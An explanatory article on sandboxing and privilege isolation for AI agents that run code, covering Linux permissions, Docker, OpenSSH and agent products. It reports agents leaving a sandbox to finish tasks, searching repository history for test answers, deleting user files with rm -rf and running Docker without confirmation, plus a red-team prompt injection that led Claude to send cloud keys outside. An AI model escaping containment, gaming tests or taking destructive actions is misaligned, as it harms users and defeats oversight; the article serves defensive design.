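# Sandboxing and privilege isolation for AI agents that run code

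## Why an agent's code needs a boundary, and the operating-system terms involved

Sandboxing means running a program under rules that limit what it can read, change and contact. Privilege isolation means splitting a system into parts with different rights, so that an attacker who takes over one part does not gain the rights of the others. Both practices are decades older than language models and now have a new use with AI agents. An agent here is a language model with tools for running commands and code on a computer. It can fix a bug, install a package and test the result, but it can also delete a directory or send a password file to a stranger. The damage it can do depends on what the computer's rules allow its code to access.

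These designs have two parts, a service process and an execution environment. The service process is the long-running program that communicates with the model, keeps the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) and sends code to be run. In products, it is called a harness, gateway or orchestrator. The agent's code runs in the execution environment, which has fewer rights and may be a restricted process, a container or a virtual machine. The sandbox is the execution environment together with the rules that limit it. The workspace is the directory of files for the agent to read and change.

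### What an agent does in one turn

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to run commands. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes a service at OpenAI that forwards the model's proposed command to a container and returns the output to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The service process sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints that file. The service process has the command run, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message instead of a tool call. Everything from the user's request to that message is one turn, which can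 include hundreds of tool calls.

The output of each command becomes part of the next prompt, so if a command prints `README.md`, the model reads whatever the file's author wrote. An attacker can therefore plant instructions for the model to follow, which is called prompt injection. The resulting commands run with the rights of whatever account the service process uses for them. For coding agents, that is often the user's own account, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The guide ranks injection through repositories, pull requests and instruction files as the primary threat to these tools. A sandbox covers only the commands that pass through it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

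### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, divides the risks into three groups by source. The first is user misuse, whether malicious or careless, such as asking the agent to bypass an annoying check or running a destructive command without understanding it. The second is model misbehaviour, a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to finish a task and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. A better model does not necessarily reduce this risk. It misreads fewer situations and makes fewer obvious errors than a weaker one, but it is better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The third source is outside attackers, who may use prompt injection or attack the software around the model by conventional means.

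A limit on the execution environment works the same way whether the threat comes from a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. If a credential never enters the sandbox, code in the sandbox cannot leak it. Training and classifiers (models that label inputs or actions as safe or unsafe) change how likely a failure is, but not how much damage it could do. Anthropic calls this potential damage the blast radius, and it grows as people give agents more access.

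### Asking a person to approve each command

The simplest protection is to ask the user for approval before the agent acts. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched, it could read files freely but needed approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, and they paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a later Anthropic announcement from August 2026, puts the approval rate at 97%.

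A high approval rate proves little by itself because, as Anthropic concedes, most of the commands were probably harmless. A better test is to show people commands they should refuse. The blog Hyrax reports that when Anthropic did this, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures are second-hand and come from a company arguing for automatic approval over manual approval. Still, the fall within a session is what one would expect if fatigue, rather than ignorance, explained most of the misses.

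Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox on the user's own machine. By default, Claude Code's commands could read files, write only inside the workspace and reach no network. Permission prompts fell by 84%. With fewer prompts, users can give each one more attention, which should reduce fatigue, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring.

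In February 2026, an internal exercise exposed a weakness that no amount of attention to prompts would have fixed. A researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine request from a colleague, but its set-up steps included an instruction to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs.

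The failure rate of 24 in 25 comes from one prompt in one exercise, so it is not a general rate. The case is instructive because the instruction came from the user, which left nothing to detect for a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes. An approval prompt would have gone to the person the email had deceived. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can provide reliable protection in such a case, through network rules that block the transmission whatever its purpose and file boundaries that keep the keys out of the agent's reach.

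### Filtering the code before it runs

Another option is to inspect the generated code and remove or reject whatever looks dangerous, which programmers call sanitisation. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* argues against relying on it, citing a case that the company's red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses) found in a routine review. An internal analytics tool used an outside library that turned plain-language questions into Python code and ran it inside the application. The library filtered the code for dangerous operations, but the red team got past the filter through functions that the library's trusted components brought in, and could then run commands on the machine.

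This problem affects code filters in general, because they judge a program's text, while the harm depends on what the program does when it runs. A language like Python has countless ways to write the same operation, and an attacker needs only one that the filter's author did not anticipate. After the disclosure, the library's maintainers added a language-model review of the code and an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA expects attackers to find ways past the reviewing model too. It recommends relying on isolation for safety and keeping filters as an extra layer.

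Model-based checks stop more attacks than this case suggests, but they don't stop all of them. In the test that Hyrax describes, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the people did, and let the other 116 through. On a benchmark for prompt injection, Anthropic reports that single attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but that success rose to between 5% and 6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the model's responses. Failure rates like these may be tolerable for a developer who is watching the screen, but they are harder to accept in a service that runs thousands of commands unattended, where an attacker can keep trying. A file permission blocks the hundredth attempt as reliably as the first, provided that the administrator has set it correctly and the software that enforces it has no exploitable flaw.

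### Processes, users and the kernel

A process is a running program with its own area of memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware and divides it among processes. When a process needs to open a file, send data over a network or start another program, it makes a request to the kernel called a system call. A boundary at the system-call level therefore does not depend on how the code is written. A Python program can disguise its attempt to read a key file, but it must still make a system call to open that file.

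Before it can allow or refuse the request, the kernel must identify on whose behalf the process is acting. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses the word principal for the entity to which a system grants authorisations. On Linux the principal is usually a user, which the kernel identifies by a number called the UID. Every process has a UID, and every file has an owner identified by UID. A user need not be a person. For example, a Linux host might run the service process as user `svc`, with UID 990, and the agent's code in a container as user `runner`, with UID 991. The kernel treats these as unrelated users, even if the same administrator created both accounts.

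UID 0 belongs to root, the user for whom the kernel skips most permission checks. Traditional Unix distinguished only between root's processes and all others. Linux has since divided root's power into capabilities, which can be granted separately and are listed in the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*. `CAP_CHOWN` lets a process change the owner of any file, `CAP_KILL` lets it send signals to any other process, including signals that terminate it, and `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` lets it ignore file permissions. An attacker who takes over a program with one or two capabilities should therefore be able to do less damage than one who takes over a program running as root. However, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so many operations, including attaching file systems, that *capabilities(7)* calls it "the new root", and granting it loses much of the benefit of dividing root's power.

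Isolation can also change which resources are visible to a process. A namespace is a kernel feature that gives a group of processes a separate view of one kind of resource, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network. A container is a group of processes that runs in several namespaces and shares the host's kernel. A user namespace maps UIDs inside a container to different UIDs on the host; `runner` has the range 100000 to 165535 for this purpose. A virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer run by a program called a hypervisor, isolates code further. It has its own kernel, so code inside it makes system calls to this guest kernel instead of the host's.

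### How Linux decides who may open a file

Each file has an owner, a group (a named set of users) and nine permission bits. Three bits apply to the owner, three to the group and three to everyone else, and within each set the bits stand for reading, writing and executing. The Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page gives the rule for choosing among them, which one can work through in this order:

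1. If the process has `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`, as root normally does, it may read and write whatever the bits are. It may execute the file only if at least one of the three execute bits is on.
2. Otherwise, if the process's UID is that of the owner, the owner's bits decide.
3. Otherwise, if the process belongs to the file's group, the group's bits decide.
4. Otherwise the bits for others decide.

The kernel applies only one set of permission bits. If the owner's bits forbid reading, it denies the owner read access, even if the owner belongs to the file's group and the group's bits allow reading.

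Suppose the service keeps an access token in `/srv/agent/token`. The file's owner and group are both `svc`, and its permissions are `rw-r-----`, which administrators write as 640 (reading counts 4, writing 2 and executing 1). A process running as `svc` has the owner's permissions, so it can read and write the token. For a process running as `runner`, the last three bits apply, because `runner` does not own the file and is not in the group. Those bits are all off, and the process has no capability to override the check, so trying to open the file fails with "Permission denied". A root process could read the token regardless. So could `runner` if an administrator added it to the group `svc` to make some other task easier, because the group's bits, which permit reading, would then apply.

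Besides checking the file's own permissions, the kernel requires search permission (the execute bit on a directory) for every directory along the path. If `svc` owns `/srv/agent` and the directory's mode is 700, `runner` cannot use that path to reach anything underneath, even a file that is open to everyone. The service's account also has no authority over the agent's unless someone grants it, so `svc` cannot open a file that `runner` creates with mode 600, just as `runner` cannot open the token.

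### Least privilege and the example of OpenSSH

Giving `svc` and `runner` different rights applies the principle of least privilege, which security engineers usually trace to Saltzer and Schroeder. Under this principle, every program and user should work with the least privilege the job requires. An agent's code also raises the problem that their paper's glossary calls confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data to anyone else.

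The best-known application of least privilege inside a single program is in OpenSSH, which provides remote login over the internet. Its server needed root privileges for as long as a user stayed connected, for tasks such as proving its identity with a private key and setting up terminals. The same process also interpreted data from anyone on the network, so a bug in that code could give root privileges to someone who had never logged in. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server in two. A small privileged process, the monitor, starts an unprivileged child that handles all the network traffic. Before the user logs in, the child runs under a UID that nothing else uses and can access only an empty directory. After login, it has only that user's rights.

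When the child needs to perform a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor over a private channel. The monitor keeps a table of the requests that are valid at each stage of the login, some of which are valid only once, and shuts down if it receives any other. The form of the requests also protects the server's private key, because the child can request that the monitor sign a particular value with the key but cannot request the key itself.

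After the split, 67.7% of OpenSSH's lines of code, counting outside libraries, ran without privilege. Provos and colleagues roughly estimate that about two thirds of future programming errors would therefore no longer lead to root, assuming errors are spread fairly evenly through the code. Their review of five serious vulnerabilities is more persuasive. They found that the split would have kept each one from yielding root, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have caught. Some of these flaws were unknown when they designed the split. Logins were barely slower, with a compressed login taking 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. Privilege separation is now mandatory in OpenSSH.

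Despite the split, an attacker in control of the child could open connections to other machines on the local network, gather some information about the system, use up memory and processor time, or send malformed requests to try to find an error in the monitor. The analysis also assumes that the kernel's system calls have no exploitable flaws.

In the agent's case, `svc` corresponds to the monitor and `runner` to the child. The agent's position is worse because an attacker must find a programming error before OpenSSH's child will run foreign code, whereas an agent's execution environment routinely runs unreviewed code. The service process therefore has to treat every request and every file from that environment as possibly hostile from the first command.

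## Separating the service process from the code it runs

In the running example, a user has asked the agent why a Python project's tests fail. The service process runs as `svc` (UID 990) and keeps its access token for the model in `/srv/agent`, a directory that no other ordinary user can open. The project is in the workspace, `/srv/work/7`, where 7 is the job number. The agent's commands run as `runner` (UID 991) in a container without network access. The workspace appears in the container as `/workspace` through a bind mount, which makes a host directory visible inside a container. A small third program, the launcher, starts and stops containers when `svc` requests it.

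### One command from request to clean-up

The job begins in `svc` when the model sends it a tool call to run `pytest`, a program that finds and runs a project's tests. The command is still only text. An attacker may have chosen that text by planting instructions in a file the model read earlier, but has no code running anywhere. An attacker who controlled the `svc` process, by contrast, would have the token, every user's conversations and the ability to send requests to the launcher.

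Next, `svc` compares the command with its policy and accepts or refuses it. Filters on a command's text miss some attacks, so the token's safety should not depend on this check. A malicious command that passes the check still runs as `runner`, in the container, without a network. The check becomes riskier if it can also allow a command to run outside the container, or if `svc` reads its policy from the workspace, where the agent's code can edit it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. It fixed them by not reading a project's settings until the user agrees. In the example, `svc` keeps its policy in `/srv/agent`.

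`svc` cannot run the command as `runner` itself, because Linux lets a process switch to an unrelated user's UID only if it has root's power or the capability `CAP_SETUID`, and `svc` has neither. Instead, it sends the job number and the command to the launcher, which starts `pytest` in job 7's container. The launcher therefore has a privilege that `svc` lacks, and it may have many more, depending on how it creates containers. An attacker who controls the launcher can at least read and change every workspace. If the launcher runs containers with Docker in the standard way, that attacker has root on the host.

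Now `pytest` loads the project's test files and executes them as `runner`. A stranger or the model may have written these files. Their code can read, change and delete anything in the workspace, use processor time and memory up to the container's limits, and make system calls to the host's kernel, which may have flaws. It cannot open the token or contact an outside server. An attacker who controls this process can ruin the workspace or plant malicious code in it, such as an altered build script that does nothing until a developer runs it with their own rights.

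The launcher passes the output of `pytest` back to `svc`. The attacker can fill that output with gigabytes of text to exhaust the service's memory, malformed data to trigger a bug in the service, or instructions for the model. Limiting the output's length and treating it all as plain text should prevent most attacks of the first two kinds. The instructions will still reach the model, because it has to read the test results. The attacker may therefore choose the next command too, but that command will run under the same limits as the last one.

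When `pytest` finishes or exceeds its time limit, the launcher kills every process in the container, because the tests may have started background processes. `svc` cannot do this alone, since Linux does not let one ordinary user kill another's processes. Any process that survives lets the attacker interfere with whatever runs in that container next.

### OpenClaw's gateway and tool containers

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat, has a similar division. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a service process, called the gateway, that always stays on the host. When sandboxing is on, the tools that run commands and read or write files move into a container. Sandboxing is off by default, so in a fresh installation the agent's commands run on the host. *Sandboxing* describes the feature as a material limit on damage "when the model does something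 dumb", not as a perfect boundary.

When a user turns sandboxing on, the container has no network, a read-only root file system and no Linux capabilities. According to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*, it also sets no-new-privileges, which stops a process from gaining rights by starting a program that would normally confer them. Commands do not inherit the gateway's environment variables, which often hold keys.

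By default, the tools also cannot see the agent's workspace, and work in a separate directory that OpenClaw creates for the sandbox. The user can mount the real workspace with write access, or read-only, which disables the editing tools. The default is too strict for most coding. An agent doing job 7, for example, would need to read the project to diagnose the tests and write to it to repair them. Installing a package inside the container, another common task, requires network access, a writable file system and the root user, so the user has to relax three restrictions. It is safer to build a custom image (the set of files from which a container starts) with the software already in it, but the user then has to rebuild the image whenever the agent's needs change.

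The user also chooses how many sessions share a container. By default, each agent has one container for all its sessions. The other options are one container per session and one container shared by all sandboxed sessions. Suppose one agent answers both its owner's private questions and a group chat. With one container per agent, a group member could use prompt injection to plant a malicious file where the owner's commands also run, if the owner's session is sandboxed. With one container per session, the file stays out of the owner's container, provided the two containers share no writable directory.

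A separate setting controls which sessions run in a sandbox. In the mode called `non-main`, OpenClaw sandboxes group chats and other secondary sessions but runs the agent's main session on the host. This fits a threat model in which the danger comes from strangers rather than the owner. But it gives no protection when the owner asks the agent to summarise a web page that contains hostile instructions.

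OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains that the tool policy controls which tools the model may use, while the sandbox determines where they run. The policy matches tools only by name, so if an administrator denies `write` and `edit` but allows `exec`, the agent can still change files by running shell commands. To make the agent read-only, the administrator also has to deny `exec` or mount the workspace read-only so that the kernel refuses writes.

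A sandbox must also cover every way the model can run code. OpenClaw can use OpenAI's Codex as a component, and some Codex features run in a process on the gateway's host, outside OpenClaw's container. OpenClaw therefore disables these features, including users' own tool servers, on any turn when its sandbox is active, unless the administrator has routed them through the sandbox.

### Who may start containers

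Standard Docker consists of a client program and a daemon, a background process that runs as root and carries out the client's requests. The client sends these requests through a socket, a special file that lets programs on one machine exchange data. OpenClaw's default set-up uses this socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`.

Docker warns that only trusted users should control the daemon, because a caller can share any host directory with a new container without limiting the container's rights over it. For example, a caller can start a container in which `/host` is the host's `/` and change any file on the machine from inside. If `svc` had access to the daemon's socket, it would no longer be a low-privileged process, even though it would still have UID 990 and no capabilities. The kernel would still refuse its direct attempts to open root's files, but it could read and change them by having the daemon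 start such a container.

Administrators can grant this power without realizing it. Docker's instructions for Linux include adding a user to the `docker` group so that the user can run Docker commands without `sudo`, the command for acting as root. Docker warns in the same instructions that this gives the user root-level privileges. It also gives every process in the user's login session access to the socket. Putting a password on the group narrows this access, but Docker does not consider the password a security boundary, because malicious code running as the user can change the user's shell settings and wait for the user to enter the password.

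OpenClaw blocks sandboxes from mounting the Docker socket by default, because a sandbox with the socket would control the host, but the gateway itself still has access to the socket. OpenClaw's containers can therefore protect the host from the agent's commands, but they do little if an attacker takes over the gateway, for instance through a bug in how it handles a command's output. Running the gateway in its own container does not help, because OpenClaw gives that container the host's socket so it can start the tool containers alongside it.

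Filtering the requests that reach the daemon can reduce this power. Docker's *Access authorization plugin* describes the standard authorisation as "all or nothing", but an administrator can add plugins that apply finer rules. raesene (2021), in *restricting docker access with a proxy*, suggests placing a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests on another's behalf, in front of the socket and letting through only requests to certain addresses of Docker's interface. This suits monitoring software that only needs statistics about running containers, which is raesene's example. But an agent's service has to create containers, and a harmless creation request goes to the same address as one that mounts the host's whole filesystem. The filter would have to examine the contents of each request, including every option that could give a container more access.

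A narrow launcher avoids most of that work by leaving the options out of the request. In the example, it accepts three requests from `svc`: start job N, run a command in job N and stop job N. The administrator sets everything else in a file that only root can edit. These settings include the image, the user, the memory limit, the absence of a network and the workspace, which is `/srv/work/N` for job N. The command can be any text, since it runs only inside the container. OpenSSH's monitor similarly uses a short table of valid requests. Docker also advises anyone whose web server creates containers to check parameters with particular care, so that a malicious user cannot make Docker create arbitrary containers.

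An attacker can get around even a fixed path rule by replacing a directory with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path. Anthropic warns that a program must follow such links before checking whether a path is allowed, or a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. OpenClaw checks the path both before and after following links. In the example, the administrator can also make `/srv/work` writable only by root, so `runner` can change the contents of `/srv/work/7` but cannot replace the directory itself.

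With this launcher, an attacker who takes over `svc` gets the token and can run commands in any job's container, but cannot mount `/`. The launcher still has access to the root daemon, so a bug in it could give an attacker root. This is still an improvement because the launcher can be a few hundred lines long and never communicates with the model or the internet, while the service is a large program that does both.

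Rootless mode removes the root daemon by running both the daemon and its containers as an ordinary user inside a user namespace, as Docker's *Rootless mode* explains. Docker's `userns-remap` feature puts only the containers in a user namespace and leaves the daemon running as root, so it does not solve the socket problem. Rootless mode requires at least 65,536 subordinate UIDs for the user, which is exactly the size of `runner`'s range. It also relies on two small helper programs with special privileges, `newuidmap` and `newgidmap`, to set up the UID mapping.

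The rootless daemon should run as `runner`, which cannot open `/srv/agent`. If it ran as `svc`, it could mount any directory that `svc` can read, including the one with the token. An attacker who controls the daemon can access everything that `runner` can, including the workspaces of other jobs, and can start containers with a network connection. The attacker does not get root on the host unless they also find a flaw in the kernel or in one of the privileged helpers.

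Rootless mode has practical drawbacks. Options that limit a container's memory, processor time or number of processes work only on hosts with systemd (the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems) and version 2 of the kernel's control groups, which enforce such limits. Docker warns that rootless mode ignores these options on other hosts, so an administrator might believe that a runaway test has a memory limit when it has none. Even on a suitable host, an ordinary user can typically limit only memory and the number of processes. Installing the rootless daemon does not remove the standard one, so the administrator should also disable the standard daemon. Otherwise, any process with access to the old socket keeps root's power.

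A rootless daemon and a narrow launcher solve different parts of the problem and work well together. Systemd can start the launcher as `runner`, with access to `runner`'s own daemon, while `svc` can send the launcher only the three fixed requests. An attacker who takes over `svc` then cannot choose a container's mounts or network, and one who also compromises the launcher gets `runner`'s rights instead of root's. OpenClaw partly matches this design with its *Podman backend*, which supports rootless operation through Podman, an alternative to Docker. In rootless mode, the backend refuses to run the agent's code as UID 0, but the gateway still controls the container engine directly.

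### Commands that run outside the sandbox

Some tasks cannot be done in a sandbox, such as restarting a service on the host or using a device that the container cannot access. OpenClaw therefore has "elevated" execution, which runs a shell command outside the sandbox, by default on the gateway's host. The administrator can switch the feature off and can list which senders may use it. Each command may still require a person's approval, but an authorised sender can send `/elevated full` to skip approvals for the rest of the session.

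An elevated command escapes all the limits in this design at once. If it runs under the gateway's account, it can read the gateway's credentials. If that account can also use the standard Docker socket, a single elevated command can lead to root. A more cautious design would grant exceptions one resource at a time, for example by mounting one extra directory read-only.

Anthropic describes a similar weakness in Claude Code. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get it to run a command unsandboxed. The sandbox's security then depends on the same model or human judgements that it was supposed to make less important.

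If a sandbox allows no exceptions, users who cannot finish a task may disable it altogether. OpenClaw's troubleshooting list suggests turning off ordinary sandboxing as the first remedy when the sandbox's policy blocks a tool. OpenClaw has since added a stricter option that lets administrators assign a role whose sessions require a sandbox. Neither elevated execution nor the agent's own settings can override that requirement, and if OpenClaw cannot create the sandbox, the command does not run. In the running example, the launcher's short list of requests has the same effect, because it includes no request to run a command outside a container that an attacker could exploit by persuading the model or deceiving the user.

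### Where the agent loop runs

In the designs described so far, the agent loop, the part of the service process that exchanges prompts and tool calls with the model, runs outside the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, instead ran entirely inside a virtual machine (VM) on the user's computer, with the agent loop running as an ordinary Linux user. Cowork's users are less likely than programmers to understand a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. On the host, the VM could access only the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder, and no process outside the VM had the authority to grant an exception.

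This design was unreliable because any failure during VM startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM, so Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault when the VM fails. Anthropic judged that the move had minimal impact on security, since the VM still controls which files and networks the agent's code can use.

That argument holds for the code in the VM, but the loop now runs on the host. If a malformed reply from the VM triggers a bug in the loop, the attacker gains control of a process on the user's desktop instead of one inside the VM. The move also stops code in the VM from tampering with the loop's memory or its record of the conversation, which it might have done when both ran in the same machine. The greater danger is that the loop could be given the ability to run commands on the host, as in Claude Code. Moving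 the loop out of the VM makes this feature easy to add but does not require it.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers onto the host. These programs offer tools to a model through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Inside the VM they were hard to audit and tended to break when the VM changed, and some needed databases or other programs on the host. The VM no longer limits what these servers do, and Anthropic lets administrators decide which ones to allow. A user who installs a local server with broad access to files gives the agent a way around the folder restriction.

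Docker has shown how to run all of OpenClaw, including its gateway, inside a sandbox. The model runs on the host, and the gateway connects to it through a proxy that controls the sandbox's connections. Unlike OpenClaw's usual arrangement, this protects the host from a compromised gateway. But the agent's commands and the gateway now share a sandbox, and unless something inside it separates them, the commands can reach any secret in the sandbox.

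Blaxel, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, can separate privileges inside the sandbox. Each sandbox is a microVM, a VM stripped down to start quickly. Its first process is a supervisor that runs as root because it has to mount drives, configure the network and manage standby. Customers send the supervisor commands and file operations from outside the sandbox. By default, everything else in the sandbox also runs as root. If the customer names an unprivileged user in the image and enables the feature, the supervisor keeps root for its own tasks but runs the customer's commands with that user's rights.

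The supervisor is more exposed than a launcher on the host because the agent's code runs in the same VM and can contact it. Requests from outside the sandbox need credentials, but by default requests from inside do not. To keep code from gaining root through these requests, Blaxel runs them with the caller's own identity and provides no option to ask for root. Customers can also turn on firewall rules that block the agent's code from contacting the supervisor, and the sandbox will not start if it cannot install them. These protections work only if the code does not run as root, since root can remove the rules or stop the supervisor. If a customer turns on the rules but forgets to name a user, the code runs as root and the only notice is a warning in the log.

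Blaxel treats this separation as an additional layer and relies on the microVM to isolate the sandbox from everything else. The separation can still protect the supervisor and network settings inside the VM from the agent's code, which the VM boundary alone cannot do. Keeping those controls outside the VM protects them better, because a flaw in the guest kernel could give the agent's code root and let it bypass the separation.

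### Where open-source coding agents draw the line

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, each at a fixed version, and records, among other things, how they isolate the commands they run. It leaves out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source.

| Where the agent's commands or edits take effect | Agents | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
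| The user's own shell | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode | Approval rules or the user's review |
| A new subshell for each command | mini-swe-agent | A separate process, without a container |
| The user's machine, with a record of file changes | Cline | Approval settings and the ability to undo changes |
| A sandbox built from operating-system features | Codex CLI | Limits on files and network, plus a model that scores risk |
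| A Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus | The container's boundary |
| Memory, without writing edits to disk | Moatless Tools | Edits do not touch the real files |
| Nowhere, as the model cannot choose commands | Agentless | The program only interprets the model's text |

Rombaut found no common standard for interactive agents, but the table shows a pattern. The five agents that use containers all come from work on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, although people also use OpenHands interactively. None of the five built for developers at a terminal or in an editor (Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode, Cline and Codex CLI) runs commands in a container, and only Codex CLI uses an operating system sandbox. This is probably because a benchmark run has disposable files and nobody to ask for approval, while a developer wants the agent to use the files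 and programs already on the machine. The sample is small, and Rombaut did not choose it at random. These products also change quickly, so the pattern is better evidence of design habits than of how any one product works today.

Codex CLI enforces a sandbox but lets the model request wider access during a session by calling a tool named `request_permissions`. A second model scores the risk of proposed actions from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 80. This check may stop many bad requests, but an attacker can target the mechanism for widening access, which a fixed sandbox does not have.

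The container agents also differ in how they send commands into the container. Most have Docker execute each command there directly. OpenHands runs a small server inside the container, and its controller on the host sends that server requests over HTTP. Once the container is running, the controller doesn't need to contact the Docker daemon for each command. Because the server shares the container with the agent's code, the controller has to treat the server's replies as no more trustworthy than the commands' output.

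## Running the agent's code under a different user account

In the running example, the container hides most of the host's files from the agent's code. The account `runner` still restricts the code's access to files if an administrator mounts the wrong directory into the container, or if the code gets out of the container without gaining root. To see what the account contributes alone, suppose a process runs as `runner` directly on the host. The kernel then controls access to ordinary files using only UIDs, groups and permission bits.

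### What `svc` and `runner` can each do

| Item | Owner, group | Mode | `svc` can | `runner` can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service's directory, `/srv/agent` | `svc`, `svc` | 700 | List, add and remove files | Do nothing |
| Configuration, `/srv/agent/policy.json` | `svc`, `svc` | 600 | Read, change, delete | Do nothing |
| Credentials, `/srv/agent/token` | `svc`, `svc` | 640 | Read, change, delete | Do nothing |
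| Log, `/srv/agent/7.log` | `svc`, `svc` | 640 | Read, change, delete | Do nothing |
| Launcher's settings, `/etc/launcher.conf` | `root`, `root` | 644 | Read | Read |
| Workspace, `/srv/work/7` | `runner`, `svc` | 750 | List files | List, add and remove files |
| A file in it, `/srv/work/7/test_parser.py` | `runner`, `runner` | 644 | Read | Read, change, delete |

When a user tries to delete a file, Linux checks for write and search permission on the directory that contains it and ignores the file's own permissions. Suppose the administrator puts a build script owned by root in the workspace, with mode 644, so that the agent cannot tamper with it. `runner` cannot edit the script, but it can delete it and create another with the same name. Likewise, making root the owner of `policy.json` would not protect the policy from an attacker who controls `svc`, because `svc` owns the directory. The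 administrator would have to move the file to a directory that only root can write to, such as `/etc`. `runner` cannot alter or erase the log, but an attacker who takes over `svc` can, so the record is safe only if the service also sends copies somewhere that `svc` cannot change.

`svc` can read the test file but cannot repair or delete it, which becomes a nuisance when a job leaves files behind.

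The UID also determines which processes may interfere with each other. Just as `svc` cannot kill the agent's processes, `runner` cannot kill the service's processes or read their memory or environment variables. But the kernel treats everything that runs as `runner` as one user, so without containers, code in job 7 could kill job 8's tests and rewrite its files. If the launcher and a rootless Docker daemon also run as `runner`, the account does not protect them from the agent's code either. A service that runs jobs for people who don't trust one another therefore needs a separate container or account for each job.

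### What a second account leaves open

`runner` can read any file with mode 644 in a directory that everyone may search, and programs sometimes put secrets in such files by accident. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, Codex could not use the system's password store and silently saved credentials as plain text in a file that other users might have been able to read. Mode 700 on `/srv/agent` would stop `runner` from reading such a file there, but `runner` could still see a token that `svc` passed to another program on the command line, because by default any Linux user can list the command lines of all running processes.

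Shared temporary directories are another weak point. Any user can create files in `/tmp`, and its sticky bit stops users from deleting each other's files but not from taking a filename that another user is about to use. If `svc` always writes its results to `/tmp/agent-7.out`, `runner` can first create a symbolic link there to one of `svc`'s own files, causing `svc` to overwrite that file. Many Linux systems now refuse to follow such links, but giving each account a private temporary directory is safer.

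Local sockets can also carry requests between accounts. A socket file has an owner and permission bits, so the administrator can deny `runner` access to it. A server listening on 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to contact itself, has no such bits, so any local process can connect. A database that accepts local connections without a password therefore accepts them from the agent's code. Another report in Zhong and colleagues' collection describes Codex running Docker commands without confirmation, which gave it effective root on the host. An account outside the `docker` group could not have used Docker's socket. Restricting access to sockets can also interfere with ordinary work. A third report describes Git errors that occurred because Codex's sandbox user had no permission to use one of Git's own sockets.

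### The October 2025 deletion

In October 2025, a developer reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf`, which deletes directories and their contents without asking, from the root of the file system (issue 10077 in Claude Code's public tracker). Docker recounts the incident in a series promoting its own sandboxes. The developer was running Ubuntu under WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. The logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`. The root user owns those directories, so the kernel refused to delete their contents, but it allowed the command to delete the developer's own files.

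According to Docker, the developer had not switched off approval prompts, and Claude Code's permission check failed to recognise what the command would delete. But Zhong and colleagues note that the logs did not capture the exact command, so this explanation is hard to confirm.

Linux permissions protect users from each other and the system from its users. Claude Code ran under the developer's own account, so the kernel treated the agent's deletions as the developer's. File ownership therefore protected the operating system, which the developer could reinstall, but not the developer's own work.

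If the command had run as `runner`, the kernel would have protected the home directory too, as long as `runner` had no write permission there. A separate account would also have helped in a December 2025 case that Docker describes, in which Claude Code ran a clean-up command ending in `~/` on a Mac. The shell replaces `~` with the home directory of whoever runs the command, so under a separate account it would have used the agent's home directory, which would have contained none of the user's files.

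A separate account can't protect the project itself, since the agent needs permission to change it. Zhong and colleagues classified 207 of their reports as confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of these, the harm reached beyond the project, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). A separate account could have prevented much of this. In most cases, however, the damage stayed inside the project. People are more likely to report dramatic losses, so these shares don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs. Still, the reports include many harms that a separate account would not have prevented.

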